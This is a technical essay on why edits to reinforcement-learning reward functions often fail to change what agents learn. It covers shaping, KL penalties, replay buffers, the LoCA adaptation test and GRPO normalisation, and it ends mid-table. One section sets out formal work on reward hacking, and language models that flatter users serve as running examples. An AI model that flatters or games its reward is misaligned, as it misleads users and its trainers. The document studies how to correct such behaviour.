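Shaping that doesn't change the best policy can still change what an agent learns. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result that, in tabular Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting the table's entries at Φ instead of zero. A well-chosen potential could therefore lead the agent past a pit worth 5 to the goal, and a bad one could do the reverse. The theory is a weaker guide with neural networks. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to Φ made shaping work measurably better, although in theory it should make no difference.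 *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to changes in weight than ordinary terms. That fits the theorem, because a large enough weight on an ordinary term can change the best policy, while no weight on a potential-based term can.

### Ranges of weights, and sudden jumps

Most edits are neither scaling nor shaping. The designer changes one weight, and whether the optimum changes depends on how far.

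A policy's expected return is a sum over states and actions,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × d(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build their theory on this formula. For a given policy, d is fixed, so the return is a linear function of the rewards. The policy is optimal if its return is at least as high as that of every other policy, and each of those comparisons is a linear inequality in the rewards.

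Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to describe every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. They were working on the reverse problem, recovering a reward from observed behaviour. When the reward depends only on the state, it isn't necessary to compare whole policies. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

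Here R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the definition of an optimal policy. A grid with 25 squares and four moves gives 75 such inequalities.

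Each inequality divides the space of reward functions along a flat boundary, and the policy is optimal in the region where they all hold. This region is convex, so if a policy is optimal at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is optimal at every weight in between, and there is no need to try 0.5.

Changing the reward within a region leaves the optimal policy the same, but crossing the boundary changes it abruptly. The optimal robot crosses the flower bed at any penalty below 1.71 and avoids it at higher penalties. A designer who trains with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gets three robots that behave the same way and may conclude that the learner isn't receiving the penalty, when a penalty of 2 would have worked.

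### When no weighting picks the balanced behaviour

Suppose a language model can answer a question in three ways, and the designer scores each answer for detail and brevity. An exhaustive answer scores (10, 0), a medium one (4, 4) and a one-line answer (0, 10). The reward is w times the detail score plus (1 − w) times the brevity score.

| Weight on detail | Exhaustive (10, 0) | Medium (4, 4) | One line (0, 10) | Best answer |
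|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 4 | 1 | exhaustive |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | exhaustive |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | tie between the extremes |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | one line |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | one line |

A designer who thinks the answers are too long might lower the weight on detail from 0.9 to 0.6. This quadruples the weight on brevity, but the optimal answer is still exhaustive. Below 0.5, the optimal answer becomes a single line. No weight makes the medium answer optimal, because it scores 4 at every weight and the better of the two extremes always scores at least 5.

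If the medium answer scored (6, 6), it would win at weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so a coarse search of the weights could still miss it. It can win only if it scores above the average of the two extremes, which is (5, 5). A model that gave exhaustive and one-line answers equally often would get that average, which beats (4, 4) on both terms, and a weighted sum would reward it the same as a model whose every answer scored (5, 5).

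Designers often use a constraint instead of a weight. The designer asks for as much detail as possible while the brevity score averages at least 4, and the algorithm raises or lowers a penalty until the answers comply. The designer no longer has to search for a weight, but this doesn't produce medium answers here. The best policy under the constraint writes exhaustive answers 60% of the time and one-liners 40% of the time, which averages 6 for detail and 4 for brevity.

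To get the medium answer, the designer has to apply the rule to each answer separately. The rule could be a threshold, such as no reward for any answer that scores below 3 on either term, or a nonlinear combination, such as a reward equal to the lower of the two scores, which gives 0, 4 and 0. Averaging the scores first would favour the half-and-half mixture, because the lower of its two averages is 5, while the medium answer's is only 4. With either rule, if the model never writes a medium answer, every sampled answer scores zero and training makes no progress.

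### Penalties for leaving a reference model

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, also called the reference model and written π₀, is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy π gives. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. A little extra probability on answer y changes this total at a rate of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every answer, or else moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would raise the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

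π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now compare answers that show some behaviour with answers that don't, and suppose the behaviour earns an extra reward of Δ and all else is equal. Z cancels, and the optimal odds of the behaviour are its starting odds times exp(Δ/β), the rule behind the flattery example.

Suppose a designer wants a model to do something that it now does in one answer in 10,000, and β is 0.1.

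| Extra reward Δ | Odds multiplied by | Optimal behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 1,808 | 15% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 1.25 | 268,337 | 96% |

The optimum no longer jumps, but small rewards barely change it in absolute terms. With Δ at 0.25, the behaviour is twelve times as common as before, yet a test of 500 answers has a 54% chance of containing no example of it. Doubling Δ to 0.5 gives about seven examples in 500. In both cases the penalty keeps the rate low, so the specification is at fault.

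Only the ratio of Δ to β matters, so scaling the rewards while β stays fixed changes the best policy, as it does under an entropy bonus. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward leaves the best policy the same, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward can make it appear.

The reference model can also preserve a behaviour that would not be optimal under any weighting of the reward terms alone. Suppose it gives medium answers 90% of the time and each of the extremes 5% of the time, and that detail and brevity have equal weight. If β is 1, the optimal policy still gives medium answers 77% of the time. If β is 0.1, this falls to 0.04%. A designer who loosens the penalty to let a new reward term take effect may therefore lose behaviour that only the penalty preserved.

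### Which reward functions are interchangeable

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions share the same optimal policies in a given environment. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ(s) turns out to be the best return available from s under R₂. Optimal actions have to reach it exactly, and the rest may fall short of it by any amount. That is why a flower penalty of 3 and one of 3,000 have the same optimal policy.

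Under an entropy bonus, the size of the shortfall does matter, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that only two kinds of edit then leave the best policy unchanged. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of the same action without changing the average. For example, if the robot slips on the path half the time, adding 2 to its reward when it slips and subtracting 2 when it doesn't leaves the average the same.

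This second edit is neutral only as long as the odds of slipping stay the same. In a drier garden where the robot slips 10% of the time, it becomes a penalty of 1.6 per attempt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that a reward edit that has no effect in one environment can amount to any reward in another, wherever their dynamics differ. Showing in a simulator that an edit doesn't affect the optimum therefore shows nothing about the real robot, unless the edit is safe in every environment. Skalse and colleagues also suggest preserving the order of all policies, not just the best one, because real algorithms often stop at a policy that isn't optimal.

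Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed that preserving the whole order of policies is very demanding. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the two functions rank some two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the score under one function and lowers it under the other. They proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, then two reward functions that are not hackable must rank all policies identically, unless one of them scores every policy the same.

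If an agent can choose its policy at random at the start of an episode, two reward functions that never rank two policies in opposite orders must rank all policies the same way. They share a best policy and a worst one. The agent can mix these by playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise, and the mixture's return rises steadily with λ under both reward functions. Any other policy has the same return as some mixture under the first reward function and as some mixture under the second. If these two mixtures differed, a mixture between them would beat the policy under one reward function and lose to it under the other. The two mixtures must therefore be the same, so both reward functions rank every policy by the same λ.

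Any edit that changes the ranking therefore reverses the order of at least two policies, unless it ranks all policies equally. Both policies may be far from optimal, so the reversal may not affect the agent's behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking.

With a finite list of policies, two reward functions can rank the policies differently without reversing any pair. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward function that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the owner's preferences. One that counts only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. They proved that every reward function on a finite list of policies has such a counterpart. *Imperfect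 World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in order along the line, rank them in the opposite order, or score them all equally, so it cannot keep part of another function's ranking and turn the rest into ties.

### Behaviours that no reward function expresses

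The same geometry limits which preferences a reward function can express. Skalse, Howe and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies (each always takes the same action in the same state). They found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies from worst to best. The visit counts of the four policies are four points on a plane, and a reward function ranks the policies by how far their points lie in some direction. As that direction turns through a full circle, the order changes only where two policies tie. Each of the six pairs of policies ties at two directions, which gives 12 orders.

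In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which goals a *Markov* reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways of stating what a designer wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that in some environments a designer can want something that no Markov reward can express.

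Sometimes a reward cannot make every acceptable policy optimal without making an unacceptable one optimal too. Suppose a robot passes two doors every night and can lock each one or leave it open, and its state records only which door it is at. The designer accepts any policy that locks at least one door and wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good. If locking both doors is as good as locking only the first, then the second door's reward must be the same whether it is locked or open. By the same reasoning, so must the first door's. Leaving both open is then just as good, so the one unacceptable policy is optimal too. Abel and colleagues give an example of this form, and note that the difficulty disappears if the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they are all better than the unacceptable one. For example, the designer could give a small reward for each locked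 door.

If the designer wants *exactly* one door locked, no weight or penalty on what the robot does at each door can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The returns from locking only the first door and from locking only the second add up to the same total as the returns from locking both and from locking neither. Longer training doesn't change this.

One remedy is to record in the robot's state whether it locked the first door, so that the reward at the second door can depend on that. Another is to keep several reward numbers separate instead of adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards picks out that set. For the doors, one number could count locked doors and the other open doors, with each required to be at least one.

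Some preferences that no reward can express don't matter in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a designer who prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. No reward earned along the way can separate them, but the agent behaves the same under either. A reward can also make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving 1 for each action that agrees with it and 0 for the rest, though a designer who could write that reward would already know what the agent should do in every state.

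For environments small enough to write down in full, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that take what the designer wants and either return a reward function that expresses it or report that none exists. The algorithms run in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

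## Reward changes the agent never experiences

Suppose the delivery robot has finished training without a flower penalty and now crosses the bed on 99% of its deliveries. The designer adds the penalty of 3 and, to save time, continues training this robot instead of starting a new one. The detour is now the optimal route, but a batch of ten deliveries has a 90% chance of containing no detour. When every delivery in a batch crosses the bed, they all get the same score and the weights don't change. A new robot that picked its route at random would take both routes in nearly every batch, so the same penalty would teach it to take the detour.

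This learning fault arises because the robot's own policy determines what it learns from. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that the current policy determines which states and learning signals an agent encounters, so poor exploration limits what it can adapt to later.

### Terms that no sample triggers, or every sample does

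Write T for the value of the new term and O for the rest of the reward. The advantage of sample i is

A_i = (O_i − Ō) + (T_i − T̄)

where a bar marks the average over the batch. If T is the same for every sample, the second bracket is zero, however large T is. That happens when no sample triggers the term, and it happens just as surely when every sample does. If a model flatters in every answer, a flattery penalty of 1 lowers every score by 1 and the average by 1.

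Some algorithms, such as PPO, compare scores with a learned estimate of the return instead of the batch average. Just after the edit, that estimate is too high by the size of the penalty, so every sampled answer seems worse than expected and the updates make all of them less likely. This can disturb the policy, but it doesn't single out flattery, and it stops once the estimate has adjusted to the penalty.

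If a single weight controls the behaviour and p is the behaviour rate, a reward term worth Δ moves the weight by about α·Δ·p(1 − p) per sample on average. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, and about 0.0001 when p is 0.01% or 99.99%. A behaviour the model almost always shows is therefore as hard to shift as one it almost never shows.

Most batches contain no examples of a rare behaviour, so its reward has no effect on those policy updates, but it has a large effect on the occasional update whose batch does contain one. If each sample shows the behaviour with probability p, the chance that N independent samples contain it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

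| Behaviour rate p | 8 samples | 64 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a behaviour occurs with probability p per answer, a 95% chance of sampling it at least once takes about 3/p answers, or 30,000 for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Multiplying the reward for the behaviour by ten does not change these numbers.

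The condition is stricter for GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A group gives no signal if its answers are all wrong or all right. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that all 16 answers are wrong in 18.5% of groups if the model solves the prompt 10% of the time, in 2.8% at 20%, and in 0.3% at 30%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) counts both kinds of group, and at the worst point of its training runs 85% of groups had no effect on the weights. If a model flatters in 95% of its answers, a flattery penalty would have no effect in 66% of groups of eight, because every answer in those groups would flatter.

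The effect of a penalty depends on how often the behaviour occurs on each prompt, which the overall rate can hide. Suppose a model always flatters people who share a poem and never flatters people who ask for directions, so that half of its answers contain flattery. Every group of answers to the same prompt is then uniform, so a flattery penalty of any size has no effect, even though an overall rate of 50% looks ideal for learning. According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates do nothing.

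### Penalties that run out of samples

A penalty can also work at first and then stall. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, as other answers become more likely or the network generalises from similar answers.

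One test used a small language model that completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). The completions were short enough to calculate the exact probability that one contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly at the start of training and very little after that.

The one-weight model predicts the same pattern. With a penalty of Δ and batches large enough to average out chance, 1/p grows by about α·Δ per update once p is small. With α at 0.1 and a penalty of 1, cutting p from 10% to 1% takes about 950 updates, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 9,000.

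Zhao and colleagues got better results by changing the source of the samples. They trained a second model to produce low-reward answers and trained the main model to make those answers less likely. In the two-token test, the probability of a bad completion ended much lower than under standard training, at nearly the same average reward. The method also gave a better trade-off between average return and bad answers on models with 135 million and about a billion parameters, though both are small by current standards.

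Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, look at the same problem through the variance of the reward within a group. For a reward O + βT it is

Var(O) + β²·Var(T) + 2β·Cov(O, T)

If T is constant, the last two terms are zero, and if every attempt also fails at the task, the first term is zero too. Li and Shi trained agents on administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Penalties for breaking a rule gave a signal early on, because some attempts in a group broke it and others didn't. A bonus for following a rule had no effect until some attempt followed it, so they added a small number of scripted examples of compliance to training.

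They also tried rewarding partial progress. On theorem proving, about 16 of 40 training iterations had been useless because every attempt failed. When the agent received credit for each part of a proof it completed, no iterations were useless. On software repair, no attempt passed any of the hidden tests, so credit for passing some of them had no effect.

These remedies add the missing behaviour to the samples. Returning to an earlier checkpoint that still varied its behaviour can also do this. Raising the penalty can't, and if the penalty makes the agent stop exploring, its behaviour varies even less.

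### Making the food worthless

Psychologists who study animal learning have a standard test of whether changing the value of an outcome affects the action that earns it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They conditioned one group to dislike the food they had earned and a control group to dislike the other type. Then they let both groups press the lever while it delivered nothing.

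The rats that disliked the earned food pressed the lever less than the rats that disliked the other food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference came from which food the rats had earned by pressing. Because no food arrived during the test, the rats could not have learned then that pressing brought something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

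Psychologists call an action like this *goal-directed*. If an animal keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, they call the action a *habit*. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that rats tend to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. It also describes the usual comparison with reinforcement learning. A goal-directed animal resembles a *model-based* agent, which learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. A habitual animal resembles a *model-free* agent, which stores how good each action has been.

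Q-learning is model-free, so if its table gives pressing the lever a value of 4, reducing the food's value somewhere else leaves that entry at 4 until the agent presses again and collects the new reward. Rats can correct a habit in the same way. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats whose lever pressing did not fall after the food was devalued, as long as the lever delivered nothing. They did visit the food tray less, which shows that they had become averse to the food. When pressing delivered the unpleasant food again, one group pressed less. A group that had received eticlopride, a drug that blocks a type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing at the normal rate.

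*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of the test for language-model agents. Researchers would train an agent with rewards, then devalue the outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. Editing a reward function does neither until the agent produces the relevant behaviour and receives the new score. The paper warns that an agent can solve a task this simple in many ways, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence of how it works inside.

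### A test with two goals

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a test called local change adaptation (LoCA) for reinforcement learning agents. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, that are far apart. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives 2, and nothing else gives any reward. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that crosses it cannot leave the area until the episode ends.

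In the first phase, the agent trains from starting points throughout the environment and learns to head for T1. In the second, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and every training episode begins inside the boundary. The agent learns about the new reward but cannot go anywhere else. The researchers then test it from other starting points.

The discount in their first grid was 0.97, so 23 extra steps reduce a reward's value to just under half. Before the change, heading for T1 is best unless T2 is at least 23 steps closer, and afterwards heading for T2 is best unless T1 is at least 23 steps closer. Because the grid is only 25 squares long, changing one number reverses the best route from almost everywhere. A policy-gradient learner cannot learn this during the second phase, because every episode ends at T1 with the same reward.

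The original test measured how much further training an agent needed once it could explore everywhere again. Q-learning lost the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps before it headed reliably for T2. An agent that learned a table of the environment's rules and replanned completely after every step lost none. This held even when its learning rate was so low that it learned the second task from scratch more slowly than Q-learning. The test therefore measures the ability to spread new information separately from the speed of learning.

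Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They count an agent as adaptive if its return is close to the best possible in both phases. They compared three tabular model-based methods on a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. The three did about equally well before the change.

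| Method | What it learns to predict | Which value it updates at each step | After the reward at T1 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | the next state and reward | that of a random state | switches to T2 |
| mb-1-c | the next state and reward | that of the current state | wanders, mostly earning 0 |
| mb-2-r | the state and reward two steps ahead | that of a random state | wanders, mostly earning 0 |
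| Sarsa(λ) | nothing (model-free) | those of recently visited states | still goes to T1, earning 1 |

The second method, mb-1-c, correctly learns that T1 is now worth 1. But it updates only the value of the square the agent is standing on, and in the second phase the agent is always inside the boundary. The squares outside keep values based on the old reward of 4. An agent that starts in the middle of the grid follows these values to the boundary, where the next step is worth only about 1, and turns back.

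For mb-2-r, the problem is the model itself. Its prediction of where the agent will be in two steps depends on the agent's second action, and it learned these predictions while the agent was heading for T1. It therefore predicts that after a first step towards T2, the agent will step back to where it began. With these predictions, planning can't find a route from the middle of the grid to T2. The one-step model in mb-1-r doesn't have this problem, because the result of a single move doesn't depend on the policy.

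The model-free method earned more than the two failed planners only because a reward of 1 at the old goal is better than nothing.

The leading neural-network agents of the time also failed. MuZero, which plans with a learned model and had achieved record results on Atari games, did not adapt to the change on a simple driving task. Wan and colleagues attributed this partly to the same flaw as in mb-1-c, since MuZero updates values only for the states it visits. They then tested two other model-based agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated two-part arm that had to reach one of two targets using camera images. Both learned the first task, but neither adapted in the second phase. These agents date from 2018 to 2020, and the results are now mainly useful for showing where in an agent a reward change can fail to affect behaviour.

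### Old rewards in the replay buffer

PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a further problem, which affects many agents in ordinary training. They learn from a *replay buffer*, which stores the state, action, reward and next state for each past step. Editing the reward function changes the rewards recorded from then on, but earlier steps keep their old rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot learns by Q-learning from a buffer of its last million steps, all recorded before the flower penalty of 3 was added. If the robot keeps crossing the bed at the same rate and the learner fits the average of the recorded rewards, the penalty it learns is 3 times the share of the buffer recorded since the change. The detour becomes optimal only when that penalty passes 1.71, so more than 57% of the buffer has to be new. For the first 570,000 steps after the change, crossing the bed is still the best route under the rewards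 the robot learns from.

The same averaging occurs in DreamerV2. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that with a large buffer the agent still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 after the change, instead of 1. An even mixture of old and new records would average 2.5. Ignoring distances, T2 looks better only once the prediction falls below 2, so more than two thirds of the records around T1 must be new.

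Emptying the buffer doesn't solve the problem in LoCA. When Wan and colleagues emptied it and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, the agent predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A neural network that trains only on data from one region tends to lose what it learned about the others, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved both problems by changing which records the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest record when it is full. Theirs drops the oldest record near the new one, so records of T1 with a reward of 4 soon disappear while those from the rest of the environment stay. To measure nearness, they trained a small network on data from random movement to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

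With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q (which trains on imagined steps from its learned model) all came close to the best possible return after the change. On one task the buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. On a small grid, the largest ordinary buffers adapted for a while and then got worse, as records from around T1 crowded out the rest. The researchers note that their tests were easy because only rewards changed, exploring was simple, and on the arm task a target was about 25 actions away on average.

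Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) made the test harder in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. One variant adds random noise to every reward, and another also makes the area around T1 slippery after the change. Their agent sorts states into groups by reward and learns a separate reward predictor for each group. In every run it settled on three groups, one around T1, one around T2 and one for everywhere else. When it receives a reward unlike any it has seen, it discards the records for that group and retrains only that predictor. It adapted faster than the agent with local forgetting, including in the harder variants.

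Grouping by reward works well in an environment with three clearly different reward levels, but it would work less well for a flattery penalty, because flattery can appear in answers to almost any prompt.

No newer agent seems to have a published LoCA result. Two studies from 2026 tested DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, on a related problem, changes in physics. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), gravity suddenly doubled for a simulated walker, or its motors dropped to half strength. The agent never recovered when it kept its full buffer, but recovered quickly when it discarded the old records. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that favouring recent records helped after a permanent change but hurt when conditions kept switching back. When nothing changed, favouring recent records cut the walker's score from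 936 to 735.

These agents have to work out for themselves that something has changed, but a designer who edits a reward function knows when and how it changed and can often correct the records. If the reward function is a program that needs only the state, action and next state, the designer can use it to recompute the reward for every record in the buffer. This is called *relabelling*. It would also help with the missing detours in the garden, because the buffer may still hold deliveries from early in training, when the robot tried both routes. Q-learning can learn from those even if the current policy never goes round the bed. Relabelling is harder if the rewards came from human ratings or depended on something the buffer didn't record.

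### A term that is the same in every sample

When this is the cause, the new term has the same value in every sample the learner uses. A designer can check for this before training, as Li and Shi recommend for progress rewards, by drawing a few hundred answers from the starting policy and scoring them with the new term alone. For GRPO, the designer has to measure the spread among answers to the same prompt. In the example of poems and directions, the flattery penalty varies widely across the batch but is the same for all answers to any one prompt. For an agent with a replay buffer, the designer should also recompute the rewards for a sample of records and compare them with the stored ones.

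A programming error can look the same. For example, a misspelt name in a settings file can disconnect the term, making it zero for every sample. To rule this out, the designer can write an answer that clearly shows the behaviour and score it. If the term is still zero, the code is at fault. If it isn't, the code works, and either none of the policy's samples show the behaviour or all of them do.

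## Reward weights cancelled by normalisation or beaten by an easier term

A new reward term can vary from sample to sample, as learning requires, and still fail to change the policy. Training code usually limits or rescales rewards before passing them to the learning algorithm, which can cancel part or all of a change in weight. Even if the change reaches the algorithm intact, it may make no difference because a competing term is so easy to earn that it determines the behaviour at every weight the designer tries.

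### Clipping and running scales

*Clipping* replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, for example, clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that one learning rate would work for games with very different scores.

Suppose a language model earns 2 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for flattery, and the code clips the total to between −1 and 1. A correct answer then scores 1 with or without flattery, because 2 and 1.5 are both over the limit. Doubling the penalty to 1 doesn't help, since 2 − 1 is still 1. Only a penalty above 1 lowers the score of a correct answer that contains flattery.

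Clipping changes what training maximises, so it is part of the specification, and the designer has to apply it before comparing returns. It can also strengthen a term relative to the others. In the garden, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 cuts the reward for delivery from 10 to 1 but leaves a flower penalty of 1 unchanged. Crossing the bed now returns −0.09 and the detour returns 0.66, so a penalty that was too small before is now large enough to make the detour the better route.

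Many programs also divide every reward by a running estimate of how much recent rewards or returns vary. This shrinks every term by the same factor, which usually leaves the best policy the same, but it limits how strong any one term can become. If a term has weight w and standard deviation s, and the rest of the reward varies independently with standard deviation o, the term's standard deviation after scaling is

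w·s / √(w²s² + o²)

which can never exceed 1. Suppose s and o are both 1. Raising the weight from 10 to 20 moves the term from 0.995 to 0.999 and halves everything else, from 0.10 to 0.05. A designer who doubles a flower penalty that already dominates the reward gets a robot that learns about flowers no faster than before, and about deliveries half as fast.

### Group normalisation

Within a group of answers to one prompt, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

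A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where R_i is the answer's total reward, R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the division in a minimal example with two answers and two rewards. Each reward is 0 or 1, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
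|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 | −0.707 and 0.707 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.414 | −0.707 and 0.707 | −1 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.707 | −0.707 and 0.707 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| equal | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When advantages are normalised within a group of two, they depend only on which answer scored higher, so an answer that earns both rewards gets no stronger a push than an answer that earns one. Changing a weight therefore matters only if it creates, removes or reverses a difference in score. Suppose correctness is worth 1, and one answer is correct but flattering while the other is wrong but plain. Flattery penalties of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same advantages, and a penalty of 1.1 reverses them. If both answers are correct and only one flatters, a penalty of 0.001 pushes as hard as a penalty of 100.

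Larger groups preserve more of the differences between answers. But at any group size, multiplying every total by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of ε. So if a single term accounts for all the variation in a group, its weight cancels.

A designer can test for cancellation without a training run by passing a saved batch of scored answers through the normalisation code twice, once with the old weight and once with the new one. If the two sets of advantages are nearly identical, the next update will be too.

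### When every attempt in a group fails

The cancellation does the most damage when the main reward is rare. If every attempt at a task fails, the main reward is the same for all of them, so any small extra term alone determines the advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) analyses this case and tests it on language models playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

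An episode lasts up to 50 steps. The agent receives 10 for success, 0 for failure and −0.1 for each invalid action. Wang added a small reward for predicting what the game would show next. A program scored each prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received λ times the change in that score since the previous step. Over an episode these changes add up to at most λ, which was normally 0.1. The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't apply, despite the similar form, because the scores depend on the policy's own predictions. Even so, 0.1 is so small next to 10 that the best policy under this reward would still win nearly every game it could.

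Suppose every attempt in a group fails. The total reward for attempt i is

R_i = C + λs_i − p_i

where C is the reward they all get for failing, s_i is the sum of the changes in the prediction score, and p_i is the penalty for invalid actions. Subtracting the group's mean removes C:

R_i − R̄ = λ(s_i − s̄) − (p_i − p̄)

If the prediction part varies much more than the penalties do, the last bracket is negligible and the standard deviation of the totals is about λσ_s, where σ_s is the standard deviation of the s_i. The advantage is then

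A_i ≈ λ(s_i − s̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

and λ has dropped out. Here is an example with four attempts whose values of s are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and no invalid actions.

| Group | λ | Totals | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fail | 0.1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| All four fail | 0.01 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.004, 0.006 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| The fourth succeeds | 0.1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 10.06 | −0.503, −0.499, −0.499, 1.500 |

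The prediction term makes a difference of only 0.004 between the first and second attempts once one attempt succeeds, but 1.22 when all four fail.

The effect was even stronger in Wang's experiments because the code pooled every step of every attempt in a group, up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage in a pool of n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 when the code left out the division.

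Wang then trained a model with 4 billion parameters at three values of λ.

| λ | Largest advantages in failed groups | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1% |
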